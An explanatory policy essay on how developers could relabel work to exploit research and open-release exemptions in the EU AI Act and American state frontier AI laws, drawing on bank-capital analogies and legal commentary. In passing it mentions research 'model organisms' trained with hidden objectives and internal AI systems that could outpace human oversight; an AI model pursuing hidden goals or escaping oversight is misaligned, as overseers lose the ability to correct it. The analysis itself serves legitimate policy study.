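# How research and open-release exemptions in frontier AI rules could be gamed

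## Why an exemption in a safety rule invites relabelling

Frontier AI rules are laws that put safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually identify these frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them. The European Union adopted such rules in its AI Act of 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Some of these laws have a research exemption, which wholly or partly excludes research, testing or development activity. Some have an open-release exemption, which reduces or removes duties for models whose weights the developer publishes, usually under a free licence. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run it.

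A developer that wants to avoid the duties can change what it does, which may be what lawmakers hoped for. It can also keep doing much the same thing under a different description or legal structure. The temptation to relabel depends on what the duties are, what triggers them and how much they cost.

### What the rules require, and when

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is the model for the later state laws. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework describing how they test their models for catastrophic risk, address the risks they find and protect unreleased weights. When they release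 a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to notify a suitable authority if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains this approach by noting that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Illinois went further on checking. It was the first state to require an annual audit by an independent outsider, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement earlier, but that it was dropped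 during months of negotiation.

The EU imposes similar duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

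These duties start at different times. Some begin with training. A Californian developer falls under SB 53 once it starts a large enough training run, and an EU provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that it will. Others begin with internal deployment, when a developer uses its own model for real work inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months. California's release report is required when a developer supplies the model to outsiders. In the EU, most duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means first making the model available in the Union. Under the European Commission's non-binding interpretation, this includes some internal use, for example where the model is essential to a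 service the company sells.

How easily a company can relabel its work depends a good deal on what triggers the rule. An outsider with access to the records can, at least in principle, count the operations in a training run. It is harder to check whether a company gave a model to another firm mainly for evaluation, because that depends on the company's purpose, and the company writes most of the evidence about its purpose.

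### Why lawmakers exempt research and open release

The exemptions exist for respectable reasons. According to Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph ahead of the binding articles, the law "should respect freedom of science, and should not undermine research and development activity". *Article 2* therefore excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing done before a product reaches the market. The worry about burdening scientists is plausible. The position paper *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues to AI researchers that the Act's compliance duties can apply to their own work.

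Small developers are another concern. SB 53's opening findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs. Those estimates cover AI products in general and are of limited use for frontier models, but they show why a fixed set of duties burdens a start-up more than a company with billions in revenue.

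The argument for exempting open releases is partly economic and partly about scrutiny. The EU AI Act's Recital 102 credits openly licensed models with contributing to research, innovation and growth. Outsiders can also examine a model without its developer's permission if they have the weights. Recital 104 exempts open models from some transparency duties because openness already provides some of the transparency those duties are meant to secure. But publishing weights reveals little about the training data, so open developers must still publish a summary of that data and keep a copyright policy. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

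Exempting some private sharing can also make it easier for outsiders to scrutinize models. Under SB 53, giving a third party access to a model does not count as deploying it if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore give outside testers an unreleased model without first publishing a release report. If the law treated that access as deployment, developers would have a reason to let fewer testers in.

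Removing the exemptions would mostly hurt people whom nobody suspects of gaming them. But a frontier developer's ordinary work also looks like research. Yew and colleagues point to the "blurry line between research and application" in the AI industry, where one team may write papers and build products in the same month. A university group and a company worth a trillion dollars can both truthfully say they are doing research.

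### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between them

Evasion means breaking a rule, for example by training a model above a computing threshold and reporting a figure below it. Avoidance means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A developer could do this without lying by cutting training computation to just below the threshold and making up the lost capability in ways that the law does not count.

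Firms often avoid a rule through regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies while the economic substance stays much the same. A developer might, for instance, move a model into a separate research institute with the same staff, funders and users as before. But a laboratory that keeps a model off the market because it is still studying the model is using a research exemption as lawmakers intended.

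Many real arrangements are hard to place. Suppose a developer gives several hundred companies access to an unreleased model, calls the scheme a research programme and collects a fee. A court might find that the programme fits the exemption, or that it was a commercial release all along, and the developer cannot be sure which when it starts. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision", which they take from the legal scholar Leo Katz, for conduct that "walks the line between legal avoidance and evasion". They count a strategy as avoision only if it passes three tests:

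- it complies with the letter of the law;
- it nonetheless runs against the law's intent in some way;
- it is economically rational, for example because it costs less than compliance.

The test of intent is awkward to apply because a law can have several intents. The EU Act aims to protect people from harm and to promote innovation, and a company that relies on the research exemption can usually claim to serve innovation. Yew and colleagues' closest historical parallel is Japan's whaling, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules. They concede that there is little documentation of avoision under the AI Act so far, so the strategies they describe for AI firms are hypotheses, supported by early observations and cases from other fields. They also accept that loopholes sometimes produce innovation that benefits society.

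### What a classification is worth to a bank

Bank regulation shows in plain arithmetic why a label can be worth money. A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, including deposits. The rest is capital, which comes from shareholders and retained profits and absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount of it. Under the Basel Accord, the international agreement of 1988 on which most countries built their rules, the basic calculation is:

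required capital = asset × risk weight × 8%

The risk weight is the percentage of an asset's value that counts in the calculation. The 1988 accord set a weight of 100% for an ordinary loan to a company and 50% for a loan secured on a home. A bank therefore needed €100 million × 100% × 8% = €8 million of capital for €100 million of company loans, and €4 million for the same amount of home loans.

If the bank can move the company loans into the 50% class without changing the borrowers or their chances of repaying, it frees €4 million of capital, enough to support another €50 million of company lending. Bankers have a reason to look for such moves because they generally regard capital as their most expensive funding, since shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. Removing the assets from the calculation altogether frees even more capital. Some banks did this with conduits, legally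 separate vehicles that held assets and funded them with short-term debt.

A bank capital rule has to sort assets into classes, because a flat charge would require as much capital for safe loans as for risky ones. But once the class determines the charge, banks have a reason to get their assets into a class with a lower charge. A full exemption in an AI law works like a risk weight of zero.

### When relabelling pays

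A firm that cares only about money gains from relabelling if

burden saved > cost of restructuring + (chance of being caught × penalty)

In an invented example, a developer would spend €10 million a year on evaluations, audits and delayed releases if the full duties applied. Restructuring the work as research costs €2 million, and there is a 20% chance that the regulator catches and rejects the arrangement and imposes a €20 million penalty. The expected cost of relabelling is €2 million + (20% × €20 million) = €6 million, so the developer gains €4 million on average. If the regulator also makes the developer carry out the duties when it is caught, the expected saving falls from €10 million to €8 million and the gain to €2 million. If the penalty is the only consequence, the regulator could remove the gain by raising the chance of detection to 40% or the penalty to €40 million.

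Actual penalties differ widely. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the EU maximum for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and even a small chance of that would outweigh the hypothetical saving above. In California, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For any company that qualifies as a large frontier developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

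Large fines do not deter a firm from restructuring to qualify for an exemption if the new arrangement clearly keeps to the letter of the law. The firm has committed no breach, so it faces no penalty, however high the maximum fine. It compares only the burden of following the rule with the cost of restructuring. Heavier fines do deter evasion, and they make firms more cautious when an arrangement's legality is doubtful.

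The burden may also be modest for the best-known developers. According to the Californian findings, the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company gains little by escaping a duty to do what it already does. A developer with no such practice would benefit more, as would any developer when an evaluation or disclosure could delay a valuable release. The inequality also leaves out reputation. A company may lose more than the fine if customers and governments catch it calling a product "research".

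The saving also depends on the shape of the rule. A notch is a threshold at which the total burden jumps, so a small change in classification brings a large saving. California's threshold is a notch. A developer whose only large model took 1.01 × 10^26 operations to train is covered by the Act, but would fall outside it with about 2% less computation. If the cost of the duties rose in proportion to training computation, the same reduction would save only about 2% of that cost. Exemptions that depend on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a project is research or a licence is open, are also notches, and a change in the paperwork may be enough to qualify for them. The EU has softened its computing threshold somewhat by letting the Commission designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and by letting a provider above it argue that its model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant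 to indicate.

Banks offer some of the best evidence of how strongly firms respond to such incentives. They have been subject to risk-weighted capital rules since the late 1980s and regularly file detailed returns with their supervisors. Economists can therefore measure the response by comparing what banks held before and after a rule changed, or on either side of a threshold. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a bank's saving can be calculated in euros with a formula, while much of an AI developer's gain would be time and secrecy, which are harder to value in money. A bank can also move loans between risk classes a few at a time, whereas a frontier developer has only a handful of models.

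AI developers have no comparable record yet. The EU has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) gives January 2026 as the start date for California's law and January 2027 for New York's. Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin in 2028. Researchers won't be able to see everything regulators collect, because California exempts the summaries on internal use from its public records law.

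## Research exemptions: what the legal texts leave open

There has been little enforcement so far, so most of what can be said about the research exemptions comes from their wording. The EU AI Act's exemption puts some models and some activities outside the law altogether. The American state laws have no exemption that broad and apply to any company that trains a large enough model, whatever its reasons. Research matters under these laws mainly because giving outsiders a model to test does not count as "deploying" it. A developer whose research claim was accepted could therefore be exempt from the whole EU Act, while in California the same claim would mostly spare it from publishing a report.

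### Two exclusions in the EU AI Act

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts an AI system or model if the developer built it "specifically" for scientific research and development and put it into service with that as its "sole purpose". The exemption also covers whatever such a system or model produces, which the Act calls its "output". A system combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface or software tools. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to a customer or for the developer's own use.

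Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

Article 2(6) exempts a model that a laboratory builds solely to study how neural networks store facts, even if the laboratory runs it for years. Article 2(8) has no purpose test, so it covers even commercial product development, but only until the product goes into use. Recital 25 confirms that the company must then comply with the Act, even if the product came out of exempt research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds it unclear whether Article 2(8) covers every stage of development, from early experiments through the main training run to later fine-tuning.

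Developers must still obey other EU law while they do this work, and Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company could test a hospital triage tool on stored records without complying with the Act, but the Act would apply once it tested the tool on arriving patients. This limit is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A developer that opened an unfinished chatbot to the public and called it a test would struggle to rely on Article 2(8), since people would be using the model in real conditions and the developer would probably have placed it on the market anyway.

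The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change either provision. The changes to Article 2 concern high-risk systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, a cross-reference to data protection law, and a new power for the Commission to limit duties that duplicate product-safety law.

The words "specifically" and "sole" make Article 2(6) narrow. Pistillo takes them to mean that the developer must have built the system or model for scientific research and must use it for nothing else. Recital 25 supports this reading because it keeps any other AI system within the Act, even one used for research. This rules out the simplest form of relabelling, in which a company claims the exemption for a commercial model because some of its customers are scientists. Pistillo also cites Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a public release probably ends the exemption, since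 a released system will rarely have research as its only purpose.

Recital 109 is looser because it refers to people who develop *or* use models for scientific research. This wording might let a developer claim the exemption for an ordinary model that it merely uses for science. Pistillo rejects that reading because, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a recital cannot override an article.

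### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal research system might be able to read proprietary code or launch training runs. If the EU Act covered only released models, a developer could keep its most capable model in-house and use it every day without having any duties for it.

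Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act does cover most internal deployment. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service, and Article 3(11) defines this to include supply "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its engineers in Dublin an internal coding agent has put a system into service.
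2. A bare model can do little work inside a company. To run experiments or change code, it needs tools, permissions and computing resources. Once the company adds them, it has a system.
3. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. The duties for general-purpose models start with placing on the market, so they apply to the internal model too.

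Recital 97 matters most here because the most important duties for frontier safety fall on providers of general-purpose models. Without the recital, the Act might cover the coding agent as a system, but that would achieve little. The Act's main duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a tool for AI researchers is probably not one of them.

The opposing reading starts from Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to providers that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, but to providers of general-purpose *models* only when they place them on the market. If legislators had wanted internal use of a model to count, they could have included "putting into service" for models too. Article 3(63) also supports this reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for "research, development or prototyping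 activities" before placing them on the market. That exclusion contains neither "sole" nor "scientific". Read literally, it means that a model kept permanently for a company's own research and development never legally becomes a general-purpose model.

Pistillo replies that the Act would then, oddly, cover an internal system built on a narrow model but not one built on a more capable and potentially more dangerous general-purpose model. This is a fair point about the law's purpose, though Pistillo concedes that the result might fit a design in which model providers have lighter duties than system providers.

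Another difficulty with the argument from Recital 97 is that recitals are not binding. Pistillo discounts Recital 109 because it contradicts an article, and a developer's lawyers could argue that Recital 97 does too. Pistillo would presumably answer that the Court of Justice lets recitals "cast light" on a rule, and that Recital 97 explains what placing on the market means without contradicting anything.

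The other difficulty is an exception in Recital 97, which Pistillo mentions only in footnotes. The duties for models do not apply where a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the share of the company's code written by AI at about 90% in 2025. A company in that position could hardly claim that its coding model is not essential to its products. It could more plausibly claim the exception for a model that only runs long-range experiments, whose results may or may not end up in a product.

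Pistillo's reading seems the better one for everyday operational use but much less secure for internal research. Pistillo calls the question open. Kwon and Casper adopt the same reading but cite Pistillo for it, so their agreement adds little independent support.

Pistillo also suggests a broader reading, in which any business use counts as placing on the market. Article 3(10) requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and a 2023 EU regulation defines that phrase to include use in a company's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But Pistillo admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and courts are usually reluctant to treat two terms in one statute as synonyms.

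A developer could also argue that the Act doesn't cover internal use outside the Union. Own use counts only "in the Union", and Pistillo finds it unclear how a court would interpret those words. An American company could restrict an internal system to staff in the United States. But Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to systems run abroad when someone uses their output in the Union, so the Act could apply if the company's staff in Paris used results from an AI research system in California. To avoid this, the company would have to keep both the system and its results away from its European offices.

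A developer gains less from delay alone. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. It requires signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, so a signatory that plans to release a model can't put off the work until launch. Models that never reach the market get lighter treatment even if the Act covers them. Kwon and Casper point out that signatories must submit the detailed report on a model's capabilities and evaluations when they place the model on the market. For an internal model, the regulator mainly receives a general description of the company's safety processes.

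### Scientific research and product development

Even if the Act covers internal deployment in general, a developer can argue that Article 2(6) exempts a particular model. The outcome then depends on what counts as "scientific" research, which the Act does not define. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented research", but the Act does not define that term either.

Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which draws a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as experimentation or analysis under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research covers work related to developing a product or further developing a substance, such as scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. The distinction therefore depends on both the scale of the work and its purpose.

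Some AI research is clearly scientific rather than product-oriented. Researchers train "model organisms", models with a deliberately created fault such as a hidden objective, to study how the fault behaves and whether tests can find it. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out what computations a network performs. OpenAI, for example, trained models with an architecture like that of the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the computations easier to separate. Pistillo's examples of product-oriented research are training methods that patch weaknesses in current systems and techniques that make more efficient use of the processors running them.

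The analogy is useful for these clear cases, but neither criterion works well for frontier models. A limit on scale would exclude some undoubted science, such as the Large Hadron Collider. Scientific research also has a broader meaning in Recital 159 of the EU's data protection regulation than in REACH. It includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, which would cover almost everything a frontier laboratory does. A developer would therefore naturally cite the recital, while a regulator would cite REACH.

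A test based on purpose is no easier to apply. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that devises and tests a new learning method, which the system's developer later adapts for a commercial model. The work may have looked like basic science when it began. Even interpretability research could count as product development if engineers used it to fix a product. A regulator would have to judge the developer's purpose at the time, and the best evidence would be the developer's own planning documents.

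Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should count as product-oriented and so fall outside Article 2(6). They are probably right about a company whose business is selling models. If so, the exemption should protect rather little of what such a company does, provided a regulator can find out what a system is for.

### What counts as deployment in American law

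American legislators have mostly avoided defining science. Under California's SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, also ties deployment to third parties, and Kwon and Casper describe its provisions as nearly identical to California's.

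Illinois copied the template but added the word "researching". Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, as Levi and colleagues report. The text from the Illinois General Assembly excludes access for the primary purpose of "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the Illinois definitions as closely tracking those of California and New York. That is true of the template as a whole, but the law firm's summary doesn't mention the added word.

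A bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), uses the narrower Californian wording and excludes access for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026. It is not law, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The definition would matter a good deal if Congress passed the bill because, according to BillTrack50, it would override state laws that impose new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

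| Law | Status | Main purpose that keeps outside access from being "deployment" | Internal use that calls for a prior risk review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developing or evaluating the model | "Extensive" use |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Starts January 2027 | Probably as in California | "Extensive" use |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Registration from January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Researching, developing or evaluating the model | "Extensive" use |
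| Federal, H.R. 9925 | Introduced July 2026, not enacted | Developing or evaluating the model | Any use |

The American definitions require a "primary" purpose, which is a much weaker condition than the EU's "sole" purpose. Suppose a developer gives 300 companies paid early access to an unreleased model, and the companies use it in their daily work and return a feedback form each month. Under the EU Act, this is a supply in the course of business, and research is clearly not its only purpose. Under the American definitions, the developer can admit to a commercial purpose as long as evaluation is the primary one. None of the American texts quoted here gives a method for ranking purposes. It is also uncertain whose purpose matters when the developer wants test results and its customers want to get their work done.

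The extra word in the Illinois text, "researching", probably matters less than it seems to. The exclusion covers research on the frontier model itself, so it doesn't cover a drug company that uses the model to look for new medicines. But the word does give a developer a broader label for a scheme that has no real test plan.

The Illinois Act also leaves unclear whether a developer's sister company counts as a third party. It defines "affiliate" as a company under common control and uses the term to add up a group's revenue, but it does not define "third party". A developer that shares a model with a sister company that has millions of users can therefore argue that the model never reached a third party. A court might well reject that argument if the sister company offered the model to the public, but the outcome is less clear if its staff only used the model in their work.

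A developer that keeps access to a new model outside the definition avoids or postpones the release report, but its other duties continue. It gains only a period of secrecy about the model, which may be valuable when competitors are close behind.

The federal bill would reduce that temptation in two ways. It would let a developer postpone publishing the report on a model deployed confidentially for security or national security reasons, as long as the Commerce Department receives the report by the time of deployment. A developer with such a reason for a private preview would not need to call it an evaluation. The bill would also treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for each violation. A 90-day commercial preview wrongly treated as evaluation could cost up to $90 million.

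An earlier federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025. It would require every developer of advanced AI to join a government evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the bill only bans developers from deploying a system without complying, and it defines deployment as releasing the system outside the developer's custody. As Kwon and Casper observe, the ban would give the government no power over a system that the developer keeps in its own custody.

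### Internal use and the word "extensively"

The state laws cover internal deployment, which makes them clearer than the EU Act on this point. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". However, Kwon and Casper found that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The term could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the length of time, the volume of work or how far the company relies on the results. The definitions in the Illinois Act don't settle its meaning either.

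The term has a narrower role in the state laws than Kwon and Casper suggest when they treat it as the critical ambiguity. It appears in the provision about review before a decision. A separate provision requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, with no minimum amount of use, and the duty to send regular summaries to the state has no minimum either. A company that called its use "limited" might avoid a formal review before it started, but it would still need a process for assessing the risk of that use and would have to summarise any assessment it made.

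The ambiguity matters more because the company writes its own framework and can define "extensively" there, perhaps by setting a number of users it does not expect to reach. An Illinois auditor could object to an absurd definition but would have no statutory standard to judge it by. The federal bill avoids the problem by omitting the adverb, so the framework would have to cover any decision to "internally utilize" a model. For the very largest developers, licensed outside organisations would also assess the risks of internal use.

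An overly strict rule could also burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge. Read literally, the federal wording could require a review before a researcher tried a half-trained model for an afternoon. "Extensively" was presumably meant to exclude such brief trials, and some limit of that kind is reasonable.

Kwon and Casper propose setting the limit by what a system does. Duties could begin when a company relies on the system for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. The company's description of the project would then matter less, though the regulator would still depend on the company to report the facts. They also consider a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model. That would be easier to verify, but harmless work can use a lot of computing power and dangerous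 work very little.

### Ways round the wording

No one has shown that a developer has used any of the routes below. Pistillo analyses legal texts, as do Kwon and Casper, and neither work documents a case. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because internal use does not produce the user reports, press coverage and outside research that follow a public release.

A developer could put an ordinary frontier model inside a system built only for research. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems *or* AI models", and Pistillo asks what happens when the system qualifies but the model inside it does not. The wording could suggest that the system is exempt on its own. The model would still not be exempt, because it was not built specifically for science, so the developer would have to argue that using it in an exempt system does not count as placing the model on the market under Recital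 97. If the developer's only aim was to escape the duties, Yew and colleagues would probably call this avoision, since it would keep to the letter of Article 2(6) while defeating part of its purpose.

The exemption for "output" could be more useful. Suppose a developer builds a system solely to investigate how neural networks learn, and the system discovers a better training method. The developer publishes a paper and then uses the method in its next commercial model. The Act covers that model once it goes on sale, but the developer can argue that the research system remains exempt because its only purpose was science. A regulator could reply that a company that routinely turns such discoveries into products had a product in mind from the start. The dispute would concern AI systems that help design their successors. Pistillo singles out this internal use as potentially worrying because it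 could speed up AI progress beyond people's ability to oversee it.

Kwon and Casper point out that a company may never make a decision that clearly counts as deployment. Its engineers might try a new model on one task, then on ten, until some months later the company depends on it. The company could then argue under Article 2(8) that it was still testing the model, and under the state laws that it had not yet decided to use the model extensively.

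Gradual changes to a model raise the same problem. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day through February while connecting it to new tools. By March its capabilities may be quite different. The state laws let the company set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, and each day's change may not meet them. The next quarterly summary could reveal the difference, but the state does not receive the test data behind it. Many engineers would work this way even if no safety law existed, so a regulator could not tell from the pattern alone whether the company was avoiding disclosure.

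## Open-release exemptions: legal texts and surveys of openness

A developer that relies on a research exemption usually keeps its model private, but one that uses an open-release exemption has to publish the weights, which competitors can then use. This makes openness harder to fake than research, though a developer can limit what competitors gain by attaching a restrictive licence or publishing only a weaker model. The benefit to the developer depends heavily on which law applies. Publishing weights removes some paperwork in the EU, triggers a duty in California and New York, and can take a model out of export control altogether.

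### What the EU lifts and what it keeps

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the whole Act, except for high-risk systems, prohibited practices, and systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots and image generators. It looks like the broadest of the three open-release provisions, but Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, points out that the exceptions leave only systems such as spam filters, which had no duties to begin with. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". A developer would gain almost nothing by restructuring a product to fit it.

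Articles 53(2) and 54(6) matter more because they concern general-purpose models. They apply if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Their effect depends on whether the model counts as a systemic risk. A table in Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* shows this for the first five duties below.

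| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training data | Applies | Applies |
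| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Never applied | Applies |

The documentation for the authorities has some value for safety. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, it must describe how the developer trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The developer gives it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, on request. A foreign developer's representative must check that the documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions, according to the text of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An exempt developer must still cooperate with the Commission, which can request information from it, but does not have to prepare this documentation in advance.

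The exemption exists because openness already provides some transparency. That reason does not extend to the extra duties for models with systemic risk, so those models are not exempt. Publishing a model's weights is no substitute for testing whether it helps people build weapons, or for reporting an accident. Recital 104 therefore treats openness as insufficient reason to excuse such a model from the Act.

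Open release alone does not free a developer from the EU's heaviest safety duties. Gaming the exemption is useful mainly below the systemic-risk threshold, where it spares a developer from writing two sets of documents and, if the company is foreign, from paying for a representative. That saving matters somewhat to a start-up but very little to a company that already writes such documents for its customers.

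### Testing three licences

The exemption depends on the phrase "free and open-source licence", which the Act explains only in a recital. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal on public-sector technology, notes that the articles add little to that explanation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply much of the missing detail. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

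Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer may require credit and may require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same terms. The developer must also not monetise the model, and monetising includes more than charging a price.

A developer that publishes its model's weights under a research-only licence doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the Commission lists research-only and non-commercial terms among its examples of disqualifying restrictions. If the developer also sells commercial licences, it fails on a second ground, since free academic use combined with paid commercial use counts as monetisation.

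The Commission also lists user thresholds as disqualifying, however high. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, a condition that affects only a handful of firms. A strict rule is easier to apply, because a regulator only has to read the licence, not study the developer's motives.

Cases where a developer releases weights for free but also sells a related service are harder to judge. The developer keeps the exemption if the service is optional and people can use the model fully without it. It loses the exemption if users must buy support to access the model, or if the model is available only through a website that charges or shows paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access also counts as monetisation, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security.

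The Act's own wording is stricter than the European Commission's guidelines. *Recital 103* denies the exemption to components "otherwise monetised, including through the provision of technical support or other services". Read literally, that could exclude a developer that sells optional support, which is how many open-source companies make money. The Commission's reading is more sensible, but a court could reject it, so a developer that relies on the guidelines takes some legal risk.

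The guidelines also permit "premium versions of the model with advanced features". A developer could publish a basic model, sell a much better version that most customers would use, and claim the exemption for both. The Commission's approach gives this claim some support, because it treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. The better reading is that the premium version doesn't qualify, because Article 53(2) requires public weights and the premium version's weights are secret. But the guidelines' discussion of the exemption does not make this explicit.

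Developers could also exploit the allowance for safety terms. Licensors may restrict dangerous uses, provided the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. Without this allowance, a developer that banned the use of its model for weapons would lose the exemption. But a developer could present a restriction on rivals as a safety measure, and the regulator would then have to examine the developer's reasons after all.

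### Staying below the line

The exemption is worth having only below the systemic-risk line, so a developer with a stronger model has a reason to get a version of it under the line. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". Under the guidelines, the student's computing total need not include the computation that trained the parent. A developer could train a parent with 5 × 10^25 operations and a student with 4 × 10^24, then publish only the student, which would fall below the EU's line of 10^25 and qualify for the open-release exemption.

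The Commission has two answers to this. First, a developer that uses the parent model to generate private training data must add that computation to the student's total. Computation spent on generating synthetic data need not count if the data are publicly accessible, however, so a developer might lower its total by publishing the data set first. Second, the guidelines mention distillation as a reason for defining a model broadly, and a regulator could argue that a student made by the same company belongs to the parent's life cycle. It is unclear how that argument fits with leaving out the parent's computation.

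Open weights also allow companies to divide the work so that nobody has to document the model customers buy. Suppose developer A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and publishes it under a free licence. Start-up B fine-tunes the weights with 2 × 10^24 operations and sells the result. A is exempt from the documentation duties because it charges nothing. B does not become the provider of a new model, because the Commission's indicative limit is a third of the original computation, or 3 × 10^24 here. B may still have separate duties for the product it builds around the model.

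If A and B are unrelated, the open ecosystem is working as lawmakers hoped, but if B is effectively A's commercial arm, A has monetised its model through another company. To address this, the guidelines attribute to A any development that B does on A's behalf. A regulator would have to prove that relationship, and for a model of this size it would obtain only a set of technical documents, so the AI Office seems unlikely to prioritise such a case.

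### American law gives no discount for openness

Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deployment under the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, because it lets anyone copy and modify the model. The developer must therefore issue its release report by the time it publishes the weights, as it would for a paid service.

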